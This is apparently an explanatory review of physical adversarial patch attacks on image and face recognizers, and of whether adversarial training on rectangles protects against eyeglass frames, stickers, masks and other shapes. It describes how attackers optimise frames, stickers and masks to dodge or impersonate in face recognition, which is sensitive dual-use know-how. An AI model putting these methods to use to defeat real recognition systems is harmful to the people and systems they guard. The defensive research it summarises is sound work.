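# Does adversarial training on rectangular occlusions protect against eyeglass frames, stickers and other irregular shapes?

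## What are the attacks, and why does their shape matter?

An adversarial patch is a visible, optimised pattern that causes an image recognizer to give a wrong answer when somebody wears it or sticks it to an object. Since 2016 researchers have put such patterns on eyeglass frames, road signs, hats and face masks. One defence trains the recognizer on images in which an adversarially coloured rectangle hides part of the face or object. Attackers have no reason to use only rectangles, so the value of this training depends on whether it also protects against shapes that were not in the training images.

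### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Write f for the classifier, x for the image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

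The attacker tries to do as much damage as possible with a change no larger than ε. Under the most common measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, no colour value may change by more than ε. A typical limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people rarely notice.

How well the attacker can solve this depends on what the attacker knows. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and knows about any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these and usually computes the change on a substitute model, hoping that it also works on the real one. In *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognizers, Tong, Chen and colleagues attacked an undefended network called VGGFace with adversarial eyeglass frames. They succeeded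 on 99% of images in the white-box setting, but on only 23% when they knew neither the architecture nor the training data. A defence that holds only against black-box attacks may be succeeding because the attacker knows too little, so white-box tests give stronger evidence.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the direction in which a small change of colour raises the loss fastest. The attacker then takes a step of size α in that direction and, if the step has gone outside the permitted changes, moves back to the nearest permitted image. *AuxBlocks* (2019) gives the update as

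xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α ∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y) )

where Π stands for the move back. Many implementations keep only the sign of the gradient, so that every colour value shifts by the same amount. The name is slightly confusing, since the attacker climbs the loss and does not descend it.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues built a defence around this attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

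minimise over θ: E [ maximise over δ in Δ: L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, E for the average over the training images, and Δ for the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change for each image, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on these worst cases. In practice the defender alternates the two, running PGD on a batch of images and then taking an ordinary training step on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for continuously differentiable functions by showing that the gradient at the worst case also gives a valid direction of improvement for the whole problem. However, the procedure has no guarantee, because PGD finds the worst case only approximately.

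Shape matters because of Δ, the set of changes allowed during training. Training lowers the loss on changes inside Δ, but the objective has no term for changes outside it.

### The attack region

Somebody with a printed sticker works under different limits from somebody who edits an image file. The colours on the sticker can differ from the original as much as the printer allows, but they have to stay on the sticker. Tong and colleagues write attacks of this sort as

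maximise L(f(x + Mδ), y) over δ

where M is a matrix of the same size as the image, with a 1 at each pixel the attacker may change and a 0 everywhere else. The pixels marked 1 form the attack region. If M consists entirely of ones and ε is small, the formula describes the ordinary imperceptible attack. With a large ε and an M shaped like a pair of spectacles, it describes the eyeglass attack; with an M shaped like a few bars across a stop sign or like a disc, it describes a sticker or a patch. Tong and colleagues set ε to 8 for their whole-image attack and to 255, the entire colour range, for frames, stickers and face masks.

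*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different notation, x_adv = (1 − M)x + Mp, in which a pattern p replaces the pixels in the region instead of adding to them. The two versions can produce the same images if δ can take any value in the colour range, because setting δ = p − x gives each pixel in the region the attacker's chosen colour p.

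The loss in the formula depends on the attacker's goal and the kind of recognizer. In a dodging attack, sometimes called obfuscation, a person tries to be recognized as anyone but themselves. In an impersonation attack, which is usually harder, the person tries to pass for a specific individual, such as the owner of a locked phone.

Recognizers are also either closed-set or open-set. A closed-set system classifies each face as one of the identities in its training data. An open-set system handles people who were not in the training data. It turns each face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and declares a match if the vector's similarity to that of a stored photograph passes a threshold. Tong and colleagues give one objective for each combination.

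| System | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | maximise L(f(x + Mδ), y), the loss for the true identity | minimise L(f(x + Mδ), yₜ), the loss for the target identity |
| Open-set | maximise the distance between f(x + Mδ) and the feature vector of the person's own stored photograph | minimise the distance between f(x + Mδ) and the feature vector of the target's stored photograph |

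M appears unchanged in all four.

### Eyeglass frames, stop-sign stickers, round patches and face masks

The eyeglass attack came first, in the 2016 paper *Accessorize to a Crime*. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues optimised the colours inside the outline of thick-rimmed glasses, which covers about 6.5% of a 224 × 224 pixel face image. They started from a plain colour such as yellow and updated it by gradient descent for up to 300 steps. At each step they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern would still work if the glasses slipped. For the wearable version, they optimised over many photographs of the wearer and penalised both colours the printer could not reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Printing a pair on glossy paper cost about $0.22.

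The simulated frames achieved dodging in every attempt against three undefended closed-set networks, which recognized 2,622, 10 and 143 people. Impersonation succeeded in 91.67%, 100% and 100% of attempts, respectively. Three of the researchers then wore printed frames. Dodging worked on at least 80% of their photographs, while impersonation worked on 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target. One wearer could not dodge one of the networks at all with normal-sized frames, and reached 80% only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspected that this network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person in its training set who wore them. This single case shows that the area an attack covers can decide whether it works.

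Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked stop signs with black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. To choose where to put the stickers, they first optimised the attack over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, which revealed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then placed sticker shapes over those spots and optimised again inside them, using photographs of signs from many distances and angles. A small undefended classifier of American road signs classified the stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the stationary test images and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from an approaching car. A second set of stickers, spelling the words LOVE and HATE, succeeded in only 66.67% of the stationary images on the same classifier. Eykholt and colleagues observed that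 the position of the region affected the result, and thought that misplacement might explain part of the gap. Because the two sets differ in both outline and position, the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape.

Both of these attacks fit one person or one sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that works on any scene. They optimised a single pattern p for its average success over random images x, locations l and transformations t such as rotation and scaling:

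maximise E [ log Pr(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) ] over p

where A pastes the transformed patch into the image. In terms of the earlier formula, M moves from image to image while the pattern stays the same. The best-known version is a disc, and a later reconstruction in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) likewise used circles, covering 5% of the image. When Brown and colleagues laid the printed patch on a table beside a banana, an undefended network changed its answer from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. Their explanation is that a classifier which must give one label per image learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. The method accepts any outline. A version in the shape of a peace sign, with tie-dye colours as a disguise, kept much of its power.

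Face masks give an attacker a far larger area to print on. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) designed one pattern for everybody by projecting it onto photographs of 100 people with a three-dimensional face model, then adjusting it to lower the similarity between each masked face and the same person's stored feature vector. This is dodging in the open-set setting. They printed the pattern on fabric and had 30 volunteers walk down a corridor past a camera. Of the frames in which the system found a face, it recognized the volunteer in 74.83% when they wore no mask, 53.04% when they wore an ordinary blue mask, and 5.72% when they wore the adversarial mask. Of the 30 people wearing the adversarial mask, 29 got through unidentified. The blue mask serves as a control, showing that the pattern reduced recognition much more than hiding half the face did.

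Tong and colleagues use a coarser face-mask attack because, they argue, cloth cannot reproduce pixel-level detail. The attacker chooses only the colours in a 16 × 8 grid, which software stretches and bends over the lower face. They also test rectangular stickers placed on the forehead and both cheeks, covering about 20% of the image in total. The choice among these shapes made almost no difference to white-box dodging attacks on five undefended closed-set recognizers, which succeeded on 94% to 100% of images with frames, stickers or face masks.

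### Simulated attacks and printed ones

In most tests of rectangle-trained models, researchers don't print the pattern but paste it into the image file and give the result directly to the model. The literature calls these attacks "physically realizable", which means only that somebody could make the object.

A printed pattern passes through a printer and then a camera, and both lose information. Sharif and colleagues measured an average error of 22.9 per pixel, on the 0 to 255 scale, from printing and scanning a pattern. Their imperceptible whole-face attack changed pixels by only 1.7 on average, so printing error alone would have hidden it. Large, saturated patterns survive much better, though *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) reports that patterns designed without a model of the camera still lose much of their effect when photographed under realistic conditions.

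Simulation therefore favours the attacker, who doesn't have to deal with lighting, angle or ink. Tong and colleagues conclude that robustness in simulation is a lower bound on robustness to the printed object. The bound holds only if the simulated attacker has found a nearly optimal pattern, because a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. An attack that succeeds in simulation may still fail when printed.

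### The defender picks one shape and the attacker another

The range of objects used in attacks has grown a great deal since the first eyeglass frames. Of the 40 physical attacks on face recognition that Wang and colleagues tabulate, 13 use stickers, 6 glasses, 5 masks, 5 makeup and 1 a hat, while 10 use infrared, lasers or other light. Wei and colleagues add medical bandages, whose size and placement the attacker optimises, and 3D-printed textured meshes worn on the face. They also describe a digital attack that optimises the patch's shape as well as its colours and position. Stickers and glasses remain cheap, but according to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), recent designs often need special fabrication and equipment, or a separate optimisation for each identity.

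No defender can train on every item in that list. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) proposed training on rectangles because of two features the attacks share. Each covers part of the image, and each has to avoid suspicion, which the paper argues limits the size of the covered part but not necessarily its shape or location. A fixed-size rectangle that can go anywhere in the image is a simple stand-in for all of them.

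If a model withstood every attack within the rectangles it was trained on, it would also withstand any shape that fits entirely inside one of them, because the rectangle attacker could make the same images by leaving the surplus pixels unchanged. Eyeglass frames do not fit inside such a rectangle. A square with the same area as Sharif and colleagues' frames would measure about 57 pixels on a side, a quarter of the image's width, but the frames spread those pixels around both eyes. Scattered stickers and face masks raise the same difficulty, and the min-max formula gives no guarantee against them.

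There is still a reasonable case for expecting shape transfer, meaning robustness to attack regions whose shapes were not used in training. A model that must classify faces correctly when any one small block is filled with adversarial colours cannot depend on a single feature, which should help against occlusions of other shapes too. However, a compact block leaves most of the face clean, so the model can learn to rely on features elsewhere. That may not work against eyeglass frames, which reach both eyes, or a face mask, which covers the nose, mouth and chin.

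## How does training on adversarial rectangles work?

The method of Wu and colleagues consists of an attack and a defence. In the rectangular occlusion attack (ROA), the attacker places a rectangle of fixed size somewhere on the image and fills it with adversarial colours. Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) is adversarial training on the images this attack produces. In symbols, the attacker solves

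maximise L(f((1 − M)x + Mp), y) over the pattern p and over M in R

where R is the set of attack regions that consist of one rectangle of the chosen width and height. Any wrong answer counts as a success, so the defender doesn't have to guess whom a real attacker might want to impersonate. In one of the examples Wu and colleagues give, a rectangle of 100 × 50 pixels leads an undefended network to identify a photograph of the actor A. J. Buckley as another actor, Aaron Tveit.

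### Choosing the position

Wu and colleagues first choose the rectangle's position using a plain grey rectangle, then compute adversarial colours only there. This avoids running PGD at every position to find the most damaging rectangle. A 100 × 50 rectangle has 125 × 175 = 21,875 possible positions on a 224 × 224 face image, and each would need dozens of PGD steps.

They have two ways of choosing it. In the exhaustive search, they paste the grey rectangle into one corner of the image, run the classifier and record the loss. They then shift the rectangle by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until they have been across the whole image. The position with the highest loss wins. With a stride of 5, a 100 × 50 rectangle can take

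⌊(224 − 100)/5⌋ + 1 = 25 horizontal and ⌊(224 − 50)/5⌋ + 1 = 35 vertical positions

while staying inside the image. That makes 875 forward passes, meaning runs of the network from input to output. If the loop also tried positions where the rectangle hangs over the edge, it would need up to 45 × 45 = 2,025.

The second method uses the gradient to shorten the list. One forward and one backward pass on the clean image give the gradient of the loss at every pixel. Each candidate rectangle then gets a score,

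score = sum of (∂L/∂xᵢ)² over all pixels i in the rectangle

which takes only additions and no further runs of the network. Wu and colleagues keep the C positions with the highest scores and try the grey rectangle on those alone, with C = 30 for faces and C = 10 for road signs. The following table gives the resulting cost per image, counting only rectangles that lie entirely inside it.

| | Faces, 100 × 50 | Faces, 70 × 70 | Signs, 10 × 5 | Signs, 7 × 7 |
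|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| Share of image covered | 10.0% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Stride | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Forward passes, exhaustive search | 875 | 961 | 168 | 169 |
| Forward passes, gradient search | 31 | 31 | 11 | 11 |

On faces, the gradient search needs about one-thirtieth of the computation, but it can miss the worst position. The gradient describes the effect of very small colour changes, whereas the rectangle replaces the colours altogether. Neighbouring candidates also share 90% or more of their pixels, so all 30 candidates may come from the same part of the face.

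*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) compares the two searches on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. An undefended classifier kept 42.3% accuracy when the gradient search placed 7 × 7 rectangles, and 21.0% when the exhaustive search placed them. With 11 × 11 rectangles, accuracy was 13.0% and 2.4%, respectively. A defender who trains or tests with the gradient search, which needs less computation, is therefore using a noticeably weaker attack.

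Both searches may also miss the best place for an adversarial pattern. A grey rectangle does the most damage where it hides something the classifier needs, but an adversarial pattern also adds misleading features, which may work best somewhere else.

### Filling the rectangle and training on it

Once the rectangle's position is fixed, Wu and colleagues run 30 or 50 steps of PGD on only the pixels inside it. Their training settings allow each colour value to change by up to 255/2, although their code page gives the limit as 255. The two agree if PGD starts from the grey filling, because a change of 127.5 in either direction from middle grey reaches black or white. They trained one of their released face models with steps of size 4. Reaching pure black or white from middle grey takes 32 such steps, so 50 steps are enough for any colour, while 30 fall just short of the extremes.

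The defender then runs ordinary adversarial training on the attacked images, keeping their correct labels. Wu and colleagues start with a classifier that already works on clean images and fine-tune it for five epochs (passes through the training set).

Each pair consists of an elongated rectangle and a square with almost the same area. The procedure doesn't depend on straight edges. Wu and colleagues also released a face model trained with the largest circle that fits in an 80 × 80 square, which covers about 5,027 pixels, nearly the same as the 5,000 of the 100 × 50 rectangle. They published no results for that model.

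### Moving the patch while optimising it

A few months after DOA, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, proposed a similar defence in which the attacker optimises the patch's position and colours together. The patch is an 8 × 8 square on a 32 × 32 image, or 6.25% of the area, and starts at a random position. At every step the attacker updates the colours, tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most, if any does. Each step therefore takes five forward passes instead of one. A faster version tries a single random direction and takes two.

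Rao and colleagues also depart from DOA by training from scratch and using clean images for half of each batch. They keep the patch out of the central 10 × 10 pixels so that it cannot hide the object, while the DOA rectangle can go anywhere.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a model trained on squares of random colours still misclassified 99.7% of images under attack by randomly placed adversarial patches. Under the same attack, the error rate was 60.9% for a model trained on randomly placed adversarial patches and 39.6% for one trained with the full position search. The training patches evidently need adversarial colours, since getting used to missing parts of the image is not enough.

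The position of the square during training also matters. Rao and colleagues trained one model on German road signs with the adversarial square always in the same place. Its error was 3.0% against patches in that place and 85.6% against patches of the same shape and size placed at random, so changing the position alone removed nearly all the protection. This is a good reason for DOA to search the whole image.

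An exhaustive DOA search on a face uses 875 forward passes to choose a position and then at most 50 steps to optimise the colours, which may be the wrong balance for some data. When Rao and colleagues gave every training method 50 forward passes per attack, random placement with more colour updates did best on CIFAR-10, with 35.7% errors against the moving patch, compared with 56.5% for training with the full position search. On the road signs, the position search that used less computation did best.

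Rao and colleagues trained and tested only on squares, so their results say nothing directly about shape transfer.

### Whole-image training and randomized smoothing

Before proposing training on rectangles, Wu and colleagues tested whether existing defences worked. They tried ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker may change every pixel slightly, and randomized smoothing. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer.

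Neither adversarial training nor smoothing gave much protection against eyeglass frames. Under strong attacks, even the best adversarially trained face model had an accuracy below 40%, and smoothed models fell below 20%. Wu and colleagues also describe both methods as having "very limited" effectiveness against stop-sign stickers and adversarial patches.

The difference between the attacks explains much of this. Whole-image training prepares a network for changes of at most 8 in each colour value, whereas adversarial frames change some values by up to 255 and leave more than 90% of the image untouched.

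Smoothing has a similar problem, which a rough calculation makes visible. Its guarantee covers all changes up to a certain length, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). If a share q of the noisy copies gets the correct answer, the guaranteed length is

r = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With colours scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and q = 0.999, r is about 1.5. Frames that cover 6.5% of a 224 × 224 image and shift each colour value by half the range have a length of about 50. A smoothed model could in principle hold out beyond its guarantee, but the measured accuracy shows that these models mostly did not.

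*Stylized Adversarial Defense* confirms that whole-image adversarial training can be weak against rectangles, though some forms do better. Under the exhaustive version of ROA with 11 × 11 rectangles, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.4% for an undefended model, 3.0% for one trained with Madry and colleagues' method and 3.2% for one trained with TRADES, a widely used variant. Accuracy was 12.5% with feature scattering and 23.1% with the paper's own method, which pushes each training image towards the style and content of an image from another class. With 7 × 7 rectangles, accuracy was 51.0% with the paper's method and 21.0% with no defence.

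Object detectors locate objects in an image as well as naming them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, found that adversarial training on small changes across the whole image makes detectors more robust to patches, which are large local changes, so they combine it with patch training. However, standard whole-image training was a poor defence for the classifiers Wu and colleagues tested.

### Why rectangles might stand in for other shapes

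The case for rectangles rests on the point that an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion must keep an occlusion small but can choose its shape and position. A stranger may ignore a small sticker of almost any shape on almost any part of a sign. Wu and colleagues add that the change should resemble the marks and clutter people see every day. They acknowledge that the rectangle is an abstraction, since eyeglass frames are not rectangular.

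The size limit is more reasonable for some attacks than for others. The 10% rectangle used on faces is larger than Sharif and colleagues' normal eyeglass frames, which cover 6.5% of the image. But it is only about half the size of the forehead and cheek stickers in Tong and colleagues' tests, which cover about 20%. A face mask hides the whole lower face, and since the COVID-19 pandemic few people would find one suspicious.

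A second difficulty is that the argument covers only why an attacker might choose any shape. A network trained on one shape could still fail on another. *IPG* (2025), a later paper on patch training, warns that because patch attacks use specific places and shapes, a model trained on them may become robust only to the patches it has seen. Wu and colleagues' expectation that robustness would transfer between shapes is therefore a hypothesis about what networks learn, and their own tests on frames and stickers later supported it.

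### Shapes that fit inside the rectangle

For shapes that fit inside the training rectangle there is a stronger argument, because the rectangle attacker can make the same images by leaving the surplus pixels alone. If M is the rectangle and M′ a smaller attack region inside it, then

max over p of L(f((1 − M′)x + M′p), y) ≤ max over q of L(f((1 − M)x + Mq), y)

This holds for each photograph separately, whether the smaller region is a heart, a star or a thin line.

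*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses the same idea in a certified defence. The defence blanks out blocks of the image, and every possible attack region must fit entirely inside at least one block.

A shape can have a smaller area than the rectangle and still not fit inside it. On a 224 × 224 image, a disc that covers 5% of the pixels is about 57 pixels across. It fits in the 70 × 70 square but not in the 100 × 50 rectangle, although the rectangle has twice the disc's area. A disc with the same area as the 70 × 70 square would be 79 pixels across and would fit in neither.

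Eyeglass frames have only about two thirds of the rectangle's area, but they fit inside a horizontal 100 × 50 rectangle only if the glasses span less than 45% of the image's width. To fit inside the 70 × 70 square, they must span less than about 31%. Glasses that reach from temple to temple on a tightly cropped face are wider than both limits, so any protection DOA offers against them must come from what the network has learned.

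*PatchGuard* (2020), another certified defence, can treat scattered stickers as one patch by drawing a region around all of them. According to the paper, this region becomes too large to defend when the patches are far apart. On a 32 × 32 road sign, two stickers 20 pixels apart need an enclosing rectangle at least 20 pixels long, twice the longer side of the 10 × 5 rectangle used in training.

Even for shapes that fit inside the rectangle, DOA does not guarantee robustness. The inequality compares the strongest possible attacks, but DOA trains on approximations, using a grey rectangle to choose the position and 30 or 50 PGD steps to choose the colours. With a stride of 5 pixels, only shapes up to 96 × 46 pixels are sure to fit inside one of the 100 × 50 rectangles on the grid, and the last few rows and columns of the image lie outside all of them. Adversarial training also lowers the average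 loss on the training photographs, which does not guarantee robustness on a new one.

Xiang and colleagues note that a certified defence's guarantee holds against every attacker within the stated limits, while a better attack can undermine a defence that has only passed tests. Rao and colleagues trained a model on randomly placed squares, with 25 attack steps per image. Its error was 16.8% when they attacked it with 50 steps, 18.1% with 100, 37.9% with 500 and 57.2% with 1,000, using patches of the same shape and size. A model that passes a 50-step test on rectangles may therefore still fail against a smaller shape inside the same rectangle if the attacker optimises the pattern for longer.

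## Did the first tests show transfer to frames, stickers and hearts?

Wu and colleagues tested DOA against six attack regions: eyeglass frames on faces, stickers on stop signs, a square patch, a group of triangles with a circle, a single large triangle, and a heart. DOA improved robustness against all six, but some of these regions are much closer to a rectangle than others, and several of the tests used few images or people.

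Wu and colleagues had found that models with whole-image adversarial training were much more robust to the faint changes used in training than to frames and stickers, and they attributed the gap to the mismatch between those changes and the attacks. DOA trains on rectangles, which don't match the shape of glasses either, so it could have failed for the same reason.

### Eyeglass frames

For the face tests, Wu and colleagues adapted the VGGFace network to recognize ten people, with 300 to 500 photographs of each, and tested it on 470 images. They ran white-box dodging attacks inside the same eyeglass frames Sharif and colleagues used, which cover 6.5% of the pixels. Each attack took up to 300 steps of size 20, with a momentum of 0.4, so each step also carried forward 40% of the previous one.

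DOA did far better than whole-image training or randomized smoothing. Wu and colleagues show their results only as curves, but the later paper *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) gives figures for the eyeglass attack on VGGFace and the sticker attack on traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each model classified correctly.

| | Frames, 100 steps | Frames, 200 steps | Frames, 300 steps | Stickers, 10 steps | Stickers, 100 steps | Stickers, 1,000 steps |
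|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 24.3 |
| Whole-image adversarial training | 37.7 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 57.6 | 45.1 | 42.5 |
| DOA, gradient search | 85.3 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 89.8 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 90.8 |

The eyeglass-frame result is the best single piece of evidence for shape transfer in the early work on DOA. After 300 attack steps, the undefended network misclassified every face, while the network trained with the exhaustive search still recognized 85.9% of them. The frames run from temple to temple and do not fit inside either of the training rectangles, so the network must have learned something that carries over to a new shape.

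The DOA networks also lost little accuracy on ordinary photographs. Wu and colleagues' undefended network recognized 98.9% of clean faces, and the DOA networks trained with 50 PGD steps recognized between 97.4% and 98.7%. Their most robust network with whole-image training recognized less than 70%.

The 85.9% accuracy probably overestimates robustness to the most damaging frame patterns. Accuracy was still falling by about two points with every additional 100 steps, so the attack had not found the worst patterns. Wu and colleagues also used one fixed step size and did not restart the attack. A more thorough test would run it from several random starting patterns and keep the most damaging result for each image. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, the error on squares tripled between 100 and 1,000 attack steps, which suggests that a more thorough attack could lower accuracy a lot.

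The small number of identities may help the defender too. A network that only has to tell ten people apart can perhaps rely on the hair, mouth and jaw and lose little by ignoring the area around the eyes, which a network with thousands of identities may need. Still, the attack was clearly strong enough to defeat an ordinary recognizer, since it reduced the undefended network to 0% accuracy in the later figures.

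The position of the frames also makes the result harder to interpret. If a grey rectangle does the most damage when it hides the eyes, the search will often place it there, and the network will be trained to recognize people by the rest of the face. The frames would then have a new shape but cover an area that was often covered in training. Wu and colleagues did not test the frames on another part of the image, which would have separated the effect of shape from that of position.

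The first tests also used only one face architecture. Tong and colleagues later confirmed that VGGFace with DOA keeps more than 70% accuracy against frames and stickers, but they found much weaker protection on some other networks.

### Stickers on stop signs

The traffic-sign test used 40 stop signs from LISA, a collection of photographs of American road signs. Wu and colleagues kept the settings of Eykholt and colleagues' attack but made the attacker's task easier by counting any wrong answer as a success. The original attack aimed for a particular wrong sign.

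After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended classifier recognized 25% of the stop signs. The best model with whole-image adversarial training recognized under 50%, and the best smoothed model just over 60%. Wu and colleagues report that DOA models trained with the exhaustive search and 30 PGD steps recognized 90.5% for the 7 × 7 square and 82.5% for the 10 × 5 rectangle.

The figures in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* are close to these. Its two DOA models classify 92.9% and 95.6% of clean signs correctly, the same as Wu and colleagues' 7 × 7 models with 50 training steps, so they are probably the same models or very similar ones. Their accuracy hardly depends on how long the attack runs. When the attack was lengthened from 10 to 1,000 steps, the model trained with the exhaustive search lost 1.4 percentage points, compared with 18.6 for the undefended classifier. A longer attack of the same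 kind is therefore less likely to overturn the result for stickers than the result for frames.

With 40 signs, each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The improvement from 25% to 90.5% therefore equals about 26 more signs, far too many to result from the choice of test signs alone.

The sticker attack is less clearly a test of irregular shapes, because the stickers are small rectangles and the classifier was trained on rectangles placed anywhere on the sign. Unlike in training, though, several appear at once on different parts of the sign, so a classifier that has learned to do without any one part may still fail when it loses several. The result shows that robustness carried over from one rectangle to a group of rectangles, but not whether it extends to curved or ragged outlines.

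### Square patches of growing size

The third attack was Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch, which uses one pattern for many images. Wu and colleagues made it square instead of round and expected the change not to matter. They may be right, since a disc and a square of equal area are similar shapes. But the change meant that the attack no longer tested a curved outline, and models trained on 7 × 7 squares were tested on the same shape they had trained on.

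The test is more useful for judging the effect of size. The patch covered between 5% and 25% of a 32 × 32 traffic sign, while the training rectangles covered just under 5%. Wu and colleagues tested eight DOA models, one for each combination of two rectangles, two search methods and two numbers of PGD steps (30 and 50). The table gives the percentage of signs classified correctly. Each of the two middle rows is an average over the four models trained on one of the rectangles.

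| Share of the image the patch covers | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.4 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 98.3 | 82.2 | 66.8 | 54.7 | 40.4 | 33.8 |
| DOA, 10 × 5 rectangle, average | 94.4 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 78.0 | 67.7 | 53.4 |
| DOA, 7 × 7 square, average | 92.2 | 88.1 | 84.1 | 77.5 | 67.4 | 56.4 |
| Lowest of the eight DOA models | 87.1 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 49.7 |
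| Highest of the eight DOA models | 96.4 | 93.9 | 90.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 58.7 |

The protection weakens gradually as the patch grows. When the patch covers twice the area of the training rectangle, the DOA models still classify about 85% of signs correctly. At five times the area, a 16 × 16 square on a 32 × 32 sign, they classify a little more than half correctly, though some of that loss in accuracy must come from the patch hiding the sign.

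The attack is rather weak, because a single pattern that has to work on many images does less damage than one made for each image. A 5% patch leaves the undefended classifier with 75.9% accuracy, and DOA adds only about 13 percentage points on average. DOA helps most against a 15% patch, raising accuracy from 40.7% to about 78%.

These results also give some evidence of transfer between shapes. Models trained on the 7 × 7 square and models trained on the 10 × 5 rectangle both lose about four points between the clean signs and the 5% patch. That patch is a square of about 7 × 7 pixels, so it fits the training square almost exactly but is too tall for the rectangle. If models were robust only to attack regions that fit inside their training rectangle, those trained on the 10 × 5 rectangle should have done worse. The change of shape is small, however.

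*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* adds a harder classification task, ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of everyday objects and animals. It uses the LAVAN attack, which fills a small visible patch, usually a square, with optimised colours. With 5% of the image covered, accuracy was 0.1% without a defence, 12.0% with whole-image adversarial training and 50.6% with DOA and the exhaustive search. However, this defence also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.6% to 62.0%. DOA can therefore work with many classes, at least against patches, but the small loss of clean accuracy on ten faces is a poor guide to the loss on other tasks.

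### Do the proportions of the training rectangle matter?

The paired training rectangles have different proportions but nearly the same area, so comparing them gives an estimate of how much the training shape matters. On faces, Wu and colleagues found that training with 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixel rectangles gave almost the same robustness against eyeglass frames, provided that training used enough PGD steps.

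The square seemed to do better on stop signs, with the 90.5% and 82.5% reported above. The proportions may therefore matter for some kinds of image, though there are several reasons to doubt this.

The sample was only 40 signs, so the eight-point gap corresponds to about three signs. If the signs are treated as a random sample, each of the two figures has a standard error of roughly 5 or 6 points, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. One sign is worth 2.5 points, so the 90.5% figure must be an average over several runs, which the paper doesn't describe.

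The gap also depends on the search method used in training, and it nearly disappears when the gradient search chooses the positions. If the proportions themselves had a large effect, a large gap should appear with either method.

The square-patch results are further evidence that chance and training details probably explain most of the square's apparent advantage on stop signs. Averaged over search methods and PGD steps, models trained on the elongated rectangle do slightly better against small patches, and those trained on the square do slightly better against the largest. These differences are smaller than those between models trained on the same shape. Among the four trained on the 7 × 7 square, accuracy against the 5% patch ranges from 82.5% to 90.7%, and the lowest accuracy is for the model whose training took the most computation, using exhaustive search with 50 PGD steps.

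This does not mean that any training shape would work, because Wu and colleagues did not train on anything as thin as a 200 × 25 pixel strip. A 100 × 50 rectangle and a 70 × 70 square are similar, with boundaries of 300 and 280 pixels. The strip has the same area as the rectangle, but its boundary is 450 pixels and it would reach across almost the whole face.

### Triangles, a circle and a heart

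The most direct tests of unfamiliar shapes are in an appendix to the paper, where Wu and colleagues computed attacks on faces and traffic signs inside three more regions: a combination of several triangles and a circle, a single larger triangle, and a heart that covers 8% of the face. They conclude that DOA "is able to generalize successfully to a variety of physical attack patterns".

They point out that the large triangle and the heart would look suspicious on a real face or sign because they cover so much of it. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would probably choose something smaller, so the defence passed a harder test than it would normally face.

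The heart is probably too large to fit inside the training rectangles. If the 8% refers to the whole 224 × 224 image, the heart covers about 4,000 pixels. Drawn as a square standing on one corner, with a half-disc on each of its two upper sides, it would be about 81 pixels wide and 74 high. That would be slightly too big for the 70 × 70 square and much too big for the 100 × 50 rectangle. A triangle can fill at most half of a rectangle, so the largest triangle that fits in either training rectangle covers about 5% of the image. Wu and colleagues describe their large triangle as covering a significant part of the image, which suggests that it did not fit either.

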